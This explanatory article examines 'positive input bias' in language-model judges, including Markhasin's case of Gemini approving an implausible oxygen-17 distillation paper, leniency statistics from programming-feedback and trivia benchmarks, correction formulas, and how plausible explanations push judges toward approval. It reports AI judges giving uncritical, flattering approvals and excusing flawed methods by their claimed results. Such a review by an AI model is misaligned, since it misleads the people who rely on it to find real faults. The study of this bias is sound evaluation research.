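# Positive input bias in language models: approving submitted work and letting its results excuse its methods

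## What positive input bias means and where the term comes from

Positive input bias is a language model's tendency, when asked to assess a document, to accept the document's claims and approve the work unless told otherwise. Suppose a gardening society gives a model the report of a fertiliser trial. The model points out that the treated plot stood in full sun and the untreated one in shade, that nobody recorded the watering, and that the person who weighed the crop knew which plot was which. It then concludes that the trial was a success, because the treated plot's reported yield was 40 per cent higher, although the extra sun alone could explain the difference.

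The bias has two parts, and a model can show either without the other. Superficial agreement means accepting submitted work as valid without checking it. The model in the invented case would have shown this if it had just repeated the society's assurance that the two plots were comparable. Outcome-based justification means treating a good reported result as evidence that the method was sound. The model showed this when it checked the method, found problems, and then dismissed them because the yield was good.

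Procedural scrutiny, the alternative to both, means judging a method by whether it could produce the claimed result, without using that result as evidence. In the fertiliser trial, comparing a sunny plot with a shaded one can't isolate the fertiliser's effect, whether the reported gain is 4 per cent or 400. If an independent team grew the same crop on matched plots and found the same gain, that would be good evidence for the fertiliser, but the first team's trial would still be flawed.

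### Models, prompts and judges

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network whose parameters, or weights, are set by training on very large amounts of text (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review*, 2025). A prompt is the question or instruction a user gives the trained model, together with any document the user attaches. A manuscript and the request to review it therefore reach the model in the same prompt.

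In in-context learning, a model uses the text it is given as information or as examples, without changing its weights. A user who pastes in three customer letters, each labeled as a complaint or as praise, can expect the model to label a fourth in the same way. Preference training changes the weights to move the model toward answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. Zhuang and colleagues describe the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a way to fit an already trained model to the standard of being "useful, honest, and harmless".

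An LLM judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts work made by people or other models. LLM judges are attractive because they save human labor. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), people spent an estimated 200 person-hours checking programming feedback written by five models, and developers face a new batch of models every few weeks.

Two rates describe the performance of a judge that only accepts or rejects work. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid work it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid work it rejects. Overall accuracy can be high even when one of these rates is very low. If a judge approves all 100 reports in a set where 90 are sound and 10 are unsound, its accuracy is 90 per cent and its TPR is 100 per cent, but its TNR is zero.

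The two rates depend on two separate properties of the judge, discrimination and threshold. Discrimination is how well the judge distinguishes valid work from invalid work, however strict or lenient it is. The threshold is how much evidence of quality it requires before it approves work, so a lenient judge has a low threshold. Raising the threshold catches more bad work but also rejects some good work, whereas better discrimination can improve one rate without worsening the other. Judges that give scores instead of verdicts can also fail through score compression, which means giving nearly the same score to good and bad work.

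### Where the label comes from

Evgeny Markhasin, a chemist at Lobachevsky State University of Nizhny Novgorod, introduced the term "positive input bias" in 2025. To make ordinary chatbots review experimental chemistry manuscripts critically, he wrote a prompt of more than 30 kilobytes that spells out an expert reviewer's steps. He reports in *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (2025) that, with simpler versions of the prompt, a model might identify flaws in an improvised apparatus and still call the experiment successful solely because the manuscript claimed a high enrichment of a rare form of water.

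He gives the two-part description in his introduction, where he writes that models tend towards "superficial agreement or outcome-based justifications rather than deep procedural scrutiny". He names the behaviour tentatively, saying that it "can be termed" positive input bias and can also be read as outcome bias. Outcome bias is an established term in psychology for the human habit of judging a decision or method by how things turned out. Baron and Hershey documented this habit in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988).

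The evidence behind the term is limited. Markhasin developed and mainly tested his prompt on a single paper, and he lists the lack of any quantitative benchmark among the work's limitations. He named a behaviour he had observed and proposed that it occurs because a model that learns from the text it is given must accept that text to some extent. Other researchers have measured much the same behaviour under other names.

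The word "input" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Markhasin means the text that goes into the model. He cites *The input bias* (Chinander and Schweitzer, 2003) as an earlier report of input bias in people. *The input bias* uses the word for something that goes into making a product, such as working hours or the cost of machinery, and input bias there is the misuse of information about these inputs in judging how good the product is.

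In their first study, 83 people watched the same two recorded presentations. One group read beforehand that the first presenter had spent 8 hours 34 minutes preparing and the second 37 minutes, and the other group read the reverse. On a ten-point scale, the first presentation averaged 7.11 when participants believed it had taken the longer time and 5.86 when they believed it had taken the shorter. The second averaged 7.38 and 6.62. Most participants (77 per cent) thought preparation time should not influence their ratings, but they still rated the first presentation higher when they believed it had taken longer (7.23 compared with 5.77). Their difference on the second presentation was smaller and not statistically significant.

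In a second study, sixty people tasted two kinds of fudge after reading that very expensive machinery had made one and inexpensive machinery had made the other. Their preferences shifted toward whichever fudge was described as made by the expensive machinery. Again, most of them said the machinery's cost should not matter.

These people reasoned from effort to result, whereas outcome-based justification goes from the result back to the method, so Markhasin's citation supports his label only loosely. In both effects, a fact that should carry no weight changes the verdict. But the better precedent is Baron and Hershey's outcome bias, which Chinander and Schweitzer discuss as earlier work. A model could in principle also show the 2003 effect, by rating a paper higher because it mentions two years in the field, but neither part of positive input bias covers that fault.

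### Other names for much the same behaviour

Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness bias" to mean a high true positive rate (TPR) combined with a low true negative rate (TNR). Their judges decided whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid, and the term describes the pattern of the judges' errors, not the reasoning behind them. It would apply both to a judge that never looked at the program and to one that looked and excused what it found.

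Leniency bias, in *Judging the Judges* (2024), is a tendency to mark answers as correct whether or not they are. The paper's authors model it with two probabilities. With probability c the judge assesses an answer properly. Otherwise it guesses, and it guesses "correct" with probability p, regardless of the answer's merit. Written as shares of the valid and of the invalid answers, the two rates are then:

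TPR = c + (1 − c) × p

TNR = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Adding the two rates and subtracting one leaves c, so in this model c measures discrimination, while p sets the leniency, roughly as a threshold would. With c at 0.6 and p at 0.9, a judge accepts 96 per cent of valid answers but rejects only 64 per cent of invalid ones. If p falls to 0.5, both rates become 80 per cent. The judge is no better at telling good answers from bad, but it now makes mistakes at the same rate on both. Real judges presumably don't divide their work so neatly into assessment and guessing, but the model shows that a low TNR alone is not enough to tell whether poor discrimination or leniency is at fault.

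Yes-bias is a looser term that refers to a tendency to favor "yes" when answering yes-or-no questions. It can appear in judgments of work ("Is this proof valid?") and in questions unrelated to the quality of anyone's work.

Fallacy oversight comes closest to outcome-based justification. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of different kinds of model judge, describes it as ignoring logical errors in the reasoning steps and attending only to whether the final result is correct. The two differ in what the judge can check. In a worked arithmetic problem, the judge can often confirm for itself that the final answer is right, even when the steps are wrong. The result in a report of an experiment is another claim by the authors, and relying on it does not confirm it.

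### When approval counts as bias

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, can produce the same approving verdict. Unlike sycophancy, positive input bias doesn't require a user whose wishes the model can infer; a document is enough. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a benchmark of twelve judging biases, also treats sycophancy as a separate category, alongside biases related to features such as an answer's length and position.

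One could distinguish sycophancy from positive input bias by keeping the document the same and changing what the user says about it. A model is sycophantic if it approves the fertiliser trial for a user who is proud of it and condemns the trial for a user who doubts it. It shows positive input bias if it approves the trial for both, and for a user who expresses no view. The two are harder to tell apart in ordinary use, since people often submit their own work and a model may treat the request itself as a sign that the user hopes for approval. Preference training may also contribute to both.

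A judge may be right to approve most of the work it sees, because most of it may be sound. A high acceptance rate or average score is therefore evidence of bias only when compared with some standard of what the work deserved. Researchers use several such standards, and some are stronger than others.

Known validity is the firmest standard. The tester knows the work is wrong because they planted the error or because the work fails a mechanical check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. There is then little doubt that a judge that approves the work has made a mistake. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make on their own, and many kinds of work have no mechanical check.

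Where no such check exists, researchers rely on expert judgement. In the study by Jain and colleagues, human experts classified every item of feedback, counting as invalid any incorrect suggestion and any comment on code the student had not written. Their work is careful but leaves some room for dispute, because the paper describes the task's answers as objectively valid or invalid and later treats the task as representative of problems where "correctness is subjective". Markhasin used his own expert judgement to evaluate what the models wrote about one manuscript.

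Human scores are the weakest of the three. The researcher compares a model's marks with those human reviewers gave the same papers. Reviewers disagree with one another and may be too kind or too harsh, so a model that marks higher than they do may be lenient only relative to them. Averages can also mislead. A model that gives every paper a 7 will score poor papers too high and excellent ones too low, which is a problem of score compression more than of a low threshold.

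Some benchmarks of judge bias compare a judge with itself. Researchers alter a feature of the text that should not matter and check whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports a robustness rate of this kind, alongside a consistency rate for the same judge when nothing has changed. Such a test detects a judge that can be swayed by flattering language or a longer answer. But it misses positive input bias, because a judge that approves everything, both before and after the alteration, scores as perfectly robust. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* partly addresses this by also reporting each judge's accuracy on the unaltered material.

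## How models approved a flawed chemistry experiment

Markhasin's test case was a 2011 paper in *Analytical Chemistry* in which Brinda Prasad, Andrew Lewis and Erika Plettner reported making water rich in oxygen-17 from tap water, using a bowl on a windowsill and ordinary laboratory glassware. He picked the paper because he already thought its method was badly flawed. When he gave it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a short, neutral question about the method, the model replied that the method was sound.

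Oxygen-17 is a rare, slightly heavy form of oxygen. Chemists want it because it is the only form they can detect with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a standard way of probing molecules with a magnetic field and radio waves. It makes up 0.037 per cent of natural oxygen, according to *17O NMR Spectroscopy in Lithium-Ion Battery Cathode Materials*, so laboratories usually need water or gas with a much higher share, which is expensive. Water with 90 per cent oxygen-17 costs £2,000 per millilitre, according to a later review, *17O NMR spectroscopy of crystalline microporous materials*.

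The 2011 procedure, detailed in the model analyses appended to Markhasin's paper, had two stages. First, the chemists let one or two litres of tap water evaporate at room temperature in a shallow black bowl until 20 to 50 millilitres remained. They repeated this until they had pooled more than a litre, which they reported was already 40 times richer in oxygen-17. Then they boiled about 500 millilitres of it in a flask beneath a vertical glass condenser, stuffed with glass wool and left uncooled so that it would work as a distillation column. They condensed the vapour in a second, cooled condenser and collected the liquid in small fractions. The abstract claims about 90 per cent oxygen-17, and the best fraction reportedly reached 99.7 per cent.

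### The answer to a simple question

The whole prompt was "Assess soundness of the key methodology behind the main claimed result. Be specific." Gemini summarised the two stages and gave reasons for confidence in the method. It wrote that evaporation and distillation are established ways of separating isotopes, and that the authors had controlled the distillation rate and collected fractions by boiling point. It added that they had confirmed the enrichment by NMR, by measuring the water's density, and by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC-MS), which separates molecules and weighs them. The reply ended, "Therefore, the methodology behind the main result appears sound."

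The model identified no faults. It described the condenser stuffed with glass wool as an apparatus "designed for careful separation" without addressing whether the apparatus could separate these particular kinds of water. This is superficial agreement, because the fact that distillation is a sound technique in general doesn't show that this column would work.

The appeal to the measurements is closer to outcome-based justification, since Gemini inferred from the water's reported purity that the process that made it was sound. The inference has some basis, because chemists normally judge a preparation by its product, and if the water really was 99 per cent oxygen-17, something had enriched it. But Gemini had only the authors' account of the measurements. It accepted that account because the techniques were standard, although standard techniques can still give a wrong answer in a particular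 case.

The printed answer mainly shows a model that didn't look for flaws, although Markhasin presents it as an example of a model excusing flaws it had found. The answer doesn't identify any. He did see models excuse flaws while developing his prompt. He calls the use of reported results to justify a method a common failure, and at one point he asked a model how to reword the prompt to prevent it.

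### Whether the apparatus could do it

Procedural scrutiny of this experiment means asking what the bowl and the column could achieve, whatever the authors measured afterwards.

Distillation separates two liquids because one evaporates more readily than the other. Relative volatility, written α, measures the difference. When a mixture of ordinary water and oxygen-17 water boils, the ratio of ordinary to oxygen-17 water is α times as high in the vapour as in the liquid. For these two kinds of water, α is barely above 1, so each boiling separates them only slightly. If α were 2, a few boilings would separate them substantially.

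Markhasin prints two full analyses made with his long prompt, one by Gemini and one by OpenAI's o3, which use values of α between 1.003 and 1.005 for distillation. Gemini attributed its range to vapour-pressure studies from the 1960s. These figures came from models, so they need checking, and boiling points allow a rough check. Markhasin cites published values that put the boiling points of oxygen-16, oxygen-17 and oxygen-18 water within about 0.2 °C of one another. Oxygen-17 water, whose boiling point lies between the other two, should therefore boil about 0.1 °C above ordinary water. Near 100 °C, the vapour pressure of water changes by about 3.6 per cent per degree, so a difference of 0.1 °C corresponds to an α of about 1.0036.

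A distillation column repeats the small gain many times over. A theoretical plate is a stretch of column in which the rising vapour and the descending liquid have enough contact to come into balance once. Each plate changes the ratio of the two waters by a factor of α, so N plates change it by α multiplied by itself N times. The separation factor, S, is the total change required: the ratio of oxygen-17 water to ordinary water in the product, divided by the same ratio in the starting water. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the Fenske relation for the minimum number of plates:

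N = ln S / ln α

With α at 1.003, even a tenfold change in the ratio (S = 10) needs 2.303 / 0.002995, or about 770 plates.

For the 2011 claim, suppose that the evaporation had worked as reported. The water entering the flask was then 40 × 0.037 = 1.48 per cent oxygen-17, a ratio of 0.0148 to 0.9852, or about 0.015. In a 90 per cent product the ratio is 9. S is therefore about 600, and with α at 1.004 the minimum is about 1,600 plates. Gemini reached the same figure under the long prompt. The o3 analysis started from plain tap water, used an α of 1.005, and arrived at about 2,020. Other combinations give the following minimums, to the nearest hundred plates:

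| Starting water | Product | α = 1.003 | α = 1.004 | α = 1.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water (0.037%) | 90% | 3,400 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| After 40-fold enrichment (1.48%) | 90% | 2,100 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| After 40-fold enrichment (1.48%) | 99.7% | 3,300 | 2,500 | 2,000 |

All of these calculations make the experiment look easier than it would be. The Fenske relation assumes total reflux, in which all the condensed vapour runs back down the column and nobody draws off any product. Drawing some off raises the number of plates needed. The calculations also treat the water as a mixture of two kinds, ignoring oxygen-18, which is several times more common in tap water than oxygen-17 and which the column would also have to remove.

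The glass-wool column provided perhaps one of the required plates. The 2011 paper doesn't give the column's dimensions or efficiency, so the models estimated both from a photograph of the apparatus. Gemini estimated that the packed section was 30 to 40 cm long, and o3 estimated about 20 cm. Both assumed that it takes at least 30 cm of glass wool to equal one plate. Gemini estimated one or two plates in total, and o3 estimated one at most.

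The plate height is the least certain number in the calculation, because glass wool packs unevenly and neither model had a measurement. But even a large error in it would not close the gap. To fit 1,600 plates into 40 cm, each would have to be a quarter of a millimetre high, less than a thousandth of the height the models assumed. Gemini estimates that a Vigreux column, a common laboratory type, has 5 to 10 plates. The o3 analysis suggests 100 to 150 for much better equipment.

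The windowsill stage looks no more promising. Gemini assumed that oxygen-17 water evaporates about 1 per cent more slowly than ordinary water and that 1,500 millilitres shrank to 35, a 43-fold reduction. On those assumptions, the enrichment is 43 to the power 0.01, or 1.038, which would raise the oxygen-17 content from 0.037 to about 0.038 per cent. A 40-fold enrichment over the same loss of volume would require nearly all the oxygen-17 to stay in the bowl while almost everything else evaporated. *Influence of Fermentation Water on Stable Isotopic D/H Ratios of Alcohol*, a study of grape must, found a similarly weak effect for oxygen-18, whose ratio rose by about 2 per cent when tap water was evaporated for three days at 100 °C. The comparison is loose, since enrichment depends on the temperature and how much water boils away, but oxygen-18 is heavier than oxygen-17 and should be easier to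 concentrate.

Comparing the amounts of oxygen-17 before and after distillation provides another check, without α or any guess about glass wool. Five hundred millilitres of water at 1.48 per cent oxygen-17 contains about 7 millilitres of oxygen-17 water. According to the figures that the models extracted from the 2011 paper, two fractions of at least 10 millilitres each were more than 99 per cent oxygen-17, which is about 20 millilitres in total. The 100 millilitres or so left in the flask, at 29.7 per cent, would have held nearly 30 more. Distillation can't create oxygen-17, so these figures can't all be right unless the fractions came from more than one run. Neither model made this comparison, although o3 did object that the paper reports no mass balance.

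All this supports Markhasin's criticism that the procedure, as described, could not have produced the claimed water. But it doesn't explain what the GC-MS, NMR and density measurements detected. He leaves the scrutiny of those measurements to future work, so his case against the paper lacks an explanation that a full review would need.

### Two faults Markhasin had missed

The long prompt, which forbids a model to justify the method by the results, reversed the verdict. Markhasin tried it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and o3, and xAI's Grok 3. He reports that all of them fairly reliably found major flaws and concluded that the central claim was dubious or unsupported. They also raised two objections he had missed.

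Several models consistently criticised the column packing, calling a condenser filled with glass wool a poor choice and suggesting ordinary alternatives that would separate the water better. Markhasin says this detail lies outside his direct expertise, but he considers the criticism probably valid because the models agreed and his preliminary checks supported it. The plate calculation is a better reason to believe the models than their agreement, which is weak evidence because they have presumably learned from many of the same texts. Markhasin suspects that they flagged the packing because descriptions of such columns seldom mention glass wool, in which case they recognised something unusual without necessarily working out its effect.

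Only some of the runs raised the other objection, which concerned the boiling points. The chemists had collected one set of fractions at 98.5 °C and another at 99.0 °C. That gap is more than twice the difference in boiling point between oxygen-16 and oxygen-18 water, so a change in isotopes can't explain it. Ordinary weather could, because it can change air pressure by just under 2 per cent, which is enough to move the boiling point by half a degree. As Markhasin points out, the chemists neither monitored nor reported the pressure, even though they attributed a much larger drop in the boiling point of tap water to altitude. Gemini's answer to the simple question had listed the collection of fractions by boiling point among the experiment's strengths.

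This second finding is more impressive because the long prompt doesn't tell the models to check boiling points. It also suggests that the models were already able to find real problems, but that the simple question didn't prompt them to look.

The critical reviews also contain errors. o3 made a sign error in its analysis of the evaporation stage, so it calculated that the remaining water would be about 2 per cent poorer in oxygen-17, when it should be about 2 per cent richer. It also claimed that a stronger isotope effect would give a 1.6-fold enrichment, but the correct figure is 1.04. Given the same photograph, Gemini described a column heavily wrapped in foil, while o3 described one with no insulation. The 2011 procedure is still flawed, but someone who checked only whether o3 had reached the right verdict would have missed these errors.

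### What one test paper can support

The criticism of the 2011 paper comes from Markhasin, and a limited search found no reply from its authors, no correction and no independent replication. The same laboratory later used oxygen-17 water in another study. *Water Oxidation by a Cytochrome P450* (Prasad, Mah and colleagues, 2013), which also lists Lewis and Plettner as authors, describes preparing some and using it to test whether an enzyme turns water into hydrogen peroxide. The researchers saw an NMR signal where labelled hydrogen peroxide should appear, and it vanished when they added an enzyme that destroys the compound. The group evidently trusted its water, but the position of an NMR signal identifies a compound and does not show how enriched the starting water was. Reuse by the same group is also a much weaker test than replication by another.

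The later review gives a price of £2,000 per millilitre, which weakly suggests that other laboratories did not adopt the cheap method, though they may never have heard of it. Anyone repeating the procedure could check the product fairly easily. *Rapid, Quantitative Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Test for Oxygen-17 Enrichment in Water* (Peterson, Burt and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this purpose.

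The case shows that a capable model, given a neutral question and the full paper, could approve a method that a page of arithmetic casts into serious doubt. It can't show how often this happens, because Markhasin prints only one baseline answer, from one model, and doesn't say how many early runs also approved the method.

Markhasin also did not include a sound paper as a control, and a test on one flawed paper can't show whether a model would accept good work. The long prompt deliberately pushes the model towards excessive criticism, because Markhasin would rather dismiss a false alarm than miss a fault. The model might therefore reject a careful experiment too, in which case the prompt would have made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. The plate calculation is some evidence against this explanation, since it gives a specific physical reason for rejecting this experiment,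 but only a test on sound papers could settle the question.

The comparison also favours the long prompt, because he built it around this paper. Its plausibility check began as his reaction that the result seemed too good to be true, and the instruction to estimate dimensions from photographs came partly from the missing measurements of the glass-wool column. It is encouraging that the models then found what was wrong with the paper, but this was a much easier test than a manuscript whose faults nobody had studied in advance. He also chose the paper and judged the answers himself.

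The models tested also date from spring 2025 or earlier. A newer one might do the arithmetic unprompted, and rerunning the simple question would take only a few minutes. But a single refusal to approve this paper would prove as little about models in general as Gemini's one approval did, especially since Markhasin's criticism is now public and may be in the training data.

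## How often model judges accept invalid work

Measuring how often judges approve bad work requires many examples of good and bad work for which the right verdict is known. A judge that superficially agrees without checking the work should then have a high true positive rate (TPR) and a low true negative rate (TNR). Inferring superficial agreement from these rates is less certain, because a judge that checks the work but misses the errors will also have a low TNR.

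### Feedback on students' programs

The clearest measurement comes from Jain and colleagues, who used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Fourteen models, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote comments to help the students fix their programs. Each model then judged the comments from all fourteen, including its own. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models, nearly 6,000 in total, and found about 7.5 per cent invalid.

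The judges' prompt included the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results, and instructions to find the student's mistakes before ruling on each comment. Even so, most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments and rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. The prompt may have encouraged approval slightly by attributing the comments to a teaching assistant, although it also included a warning that they might be invalid.

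Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure because only 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid. On these comments, a judge with a TPR of 96 per cent and a TNR of 25 per cent would be right about 91 per cent of the time, while a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR of the fourteen judges, 53.5 per cent, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8 per cent, giving it an accuracy of about 82 per cent. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favour a judge that approves everything over the one that caught the most invalid comments.

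The judges usually overestimated how much of a model's feedback was valid, but their largest single error was an underestimate. One judge put the valid share of Qwen Coder Plus's comments at 75.2 per cent, while the experts put it at 92.8 per cent.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 assesses 100 pieces of work, of which 60 are valid. On average, its verdicts would be:

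| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 57.6 | 2.4 | 60 |
| Invalid | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 87.6 | 12.4 | 100 |

A piece has a 60 per cent chance of being valid before the judge assesses it. An approval raises that chance only to about 66 per cent (57.6 of the 87.6 approved pieces), so it is weak evidence of validity. A rejection is more informative, because about 81 per cent of rejected pieces (10 of 12.4) are invalid.

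These figures depend heavily on how much of the work is valid. If 95 of 100 pieces were valid, the same judge would approve about 95 pieces, almost exactly the right number. But it would still pass three-quarters of the invalid pieces, and about 3.8 of the roughly five pieces it rejected would be valid. An approval rate close to the true share of valid work is therefore poor evidence that a judge can find errors.

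### Correcting the approval rate

If someone has measured a judge's TPR and TNR, they can estimate the true share of valid work from its approval rate. Let p be the share of work that is valid and q the share that the judge approves. The approvals consist of the valid pieces it accepts and the invalid pieces it fails to reject:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR), and solving for p gives the correction:

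p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example with 60 valid pieces, q is 0.876, so p = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60, which is the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the formula, with confidence intervals, to report model judges' results.

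The formula becomes unstable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. J is zero when a judge approves valid and invalid work at the same rate, in which case its approval rate contains no information about p. In the example J is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate of p by almost five points. Similarly, measuring the TNR as 0.20 instead of 0.25 would lower the estimate from 60 to 47.5 per cent, and measuring it as 0.30 would raise the estimate to about 68 per cent. When q falls below 1 − TNR, as it can by chance in a small sample, the formula gives a negative share.

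Measuring the TNR precisely takes many labels when most work is valid. Estimating a TNR of 0.25 with a standard error of five percentage points requires about 75 invalid pieces. If 7.5 per cent of comments are invalid, as in the programming study, a person would have to label about 1,000 comments to find that many.

Jain and colleagues spread this effort by applying the first equation above to all their models at once. They used 196 approval rates from fourteen writers and fourteen judges to estimate 42 unknowns: each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's TPR and TNR. They fitted these values to the approval rates and penalised departures from the human labels where these existed, most heavily for the TNR. Without human labels the method failed, with a largest error of 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one writer it matched the best voting scheme, and with labels for five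 its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point figure needs careful reading because each trial used five of the six labelled writers for fitting and left only one for testing. The "largest" error in each trial was therefore that one writer's error, and the figure is the average over the six possible trials. The method still looks good, because with four or more labelled writers, even the least helpful choice of writers gave a smaller error than the best voting scheme.

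The method also assumes that a judge has the same TPR and TNR whoever wrote the work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails. Two judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard set of exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single shared TPR and TNR increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind made the wrong ranking look certain.

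This happened because Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval stretched from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another estimator, which starts from the human-labelled answers and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, did better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before relying on any corrected comparison.

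### Voting does not remove shared errors

Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. It can show that about 60 of the 100 pieces are valid, but it can't identify the 30 invalid ones among those the judge approved. The usual remedy for this is to have several judges vote.

In the programming study, a majority vote of the fourteen judges rejected only 19.2 per cent of the invalid comments. A majority vote is lenient when most of the judges are, so Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment when at least four judges call it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9 per cent of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid ones. It also reduced the largest error in estimating the share of a writer's comments that are valid, from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8.

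Both figures come from repaired data. About 9.7 per cent of the verdicts were originally missing, mostly because judges had returned them in the wrong format. With those verdicts missing, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, while the veto was much less affected. The veto still requires human labelling, because the researchers needed labels to find that four votes worked best.

More than a quarter of the bad comments were accepted by all fourteen judges, so no voting rule could have caught them, even one that let any single judge veto a comment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap among three language models. On 92 medical items that one judge had got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time, about twice the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The middle verdict of the three models did not beat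 the most accurate single judge on any dataset, although this comparison favours the single judge because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

### Separating leniency from poor discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, provides separate measures of how well a judge distinguishes valid work from invalid work and how readily it accepts work overall.

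Suppose the judge gives each piece of work an internal score for overall quality. The scores of valid pieces form a bell curve, and those of invalid pieces form another curve of the same width but with a lower average. The judge approves every piece that scores above a cut-off. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one is lenient.

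d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

c = ½ × [z(TNR) − z(TPR)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the judge in the example, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. These values indicate modest discrimination and a very lenient threshold.

If the same judge moved its cut-off to the neutral point, it would accept about 70 per cent of valid work and reject about 70 per cent of invalid work. An approved piece would then have a 78 per cent chance of being valid, up from 66 per cent, but the judge would reject about 18 of the 60 valid pieces, up from two or three.

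By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a TPR of 83.8 per cent and a TNR of 53.5 per cent, has a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45. It was stricter than a judge with a TPR of 96 per cent and a TNR of 25 per cent, but discriminated no better. The minority veto has a d′ of 1.20 and a c of −1.10, so it discriminated slightly better than that judge and was slightly stricter.

This conclusion depends on the bell curves, and the assess-or-guess model in *Judging the Judges* leads to a different one. In that model, the probability that a judge properly assesses an answer, P_c, equals Youden's J, which is 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.21 for the judge with rates of 96 and 25 per cent. By that measure, Gemini was much the better judge. Finding out which of the two statistical models is right would require the same judge's verdicts at several thresholds, not just one pair of rates per judge.

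*Judging the Judges* was an early attempt to measure judges' leniency separately from their ability to assess answers. The judges had the easy task of comparing short answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers. P_c is the chance that a judge properly assesses an answer, and P_+ is the chance that it says "correct" when it guesses instead. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69. Llama 2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, so it almost always said "correct" when it guessed. JudgeLM-7B had a P_+ of 0.19, so it usually guessed "incorrect".

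A judge inflates scores only if its P_+ is higher than the true share of correct answers, though the paper treats any P_+ well above 0.5 as leniency. Across the nine models that took the quiz, human markers accepted 69.8 per cent of answers on average. GPT-4 Turbo, whose P_+ of 0.69 counts as lenient in the paper, accepted 68.6 per cent, slightly fewer than the humans did. Llama 2 70B accepted 79.4 per cent.

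The type of error also mattered. The researchers classified one model's wrong answers by type, and GPT-4 Turbo caught 98 per cent of those that named the wrong person or thing but only 34 per cent of those that were too vague. A judge's TNR therefore depends on which mistakes the work contains, even within one task.

### Plausible explanations lower the threshold

Submitted work usually comes with an argument that it is correct. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such arguments affect fourteen multimodal judges, which are models that take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts.

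The main set had 180 questions, with 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers kept each answer the same and changed only the text that came with it. Some judges' prompts contained a plain justification, some the step-by-step reasoning behind the answer, and some an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. Two controls used text that gave the answer no real support: generic filler, and reasoning borrowed from a different question. These are the averages over the fourteen judges, with changes in c and d′ measured against the answer alone:

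| Text with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 42.4% | | |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 29.7% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 28.6% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 29.9% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic filler | 74.9% | 45.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 46.0% | 74.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

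Any plausible explanation made the judges more willing to approve an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The shift in c was clear, while the changes in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy hid most of the effect, falling by less than two percentage points, because extra approvals of right answers nearly made up for extra approvals of wrong ones.

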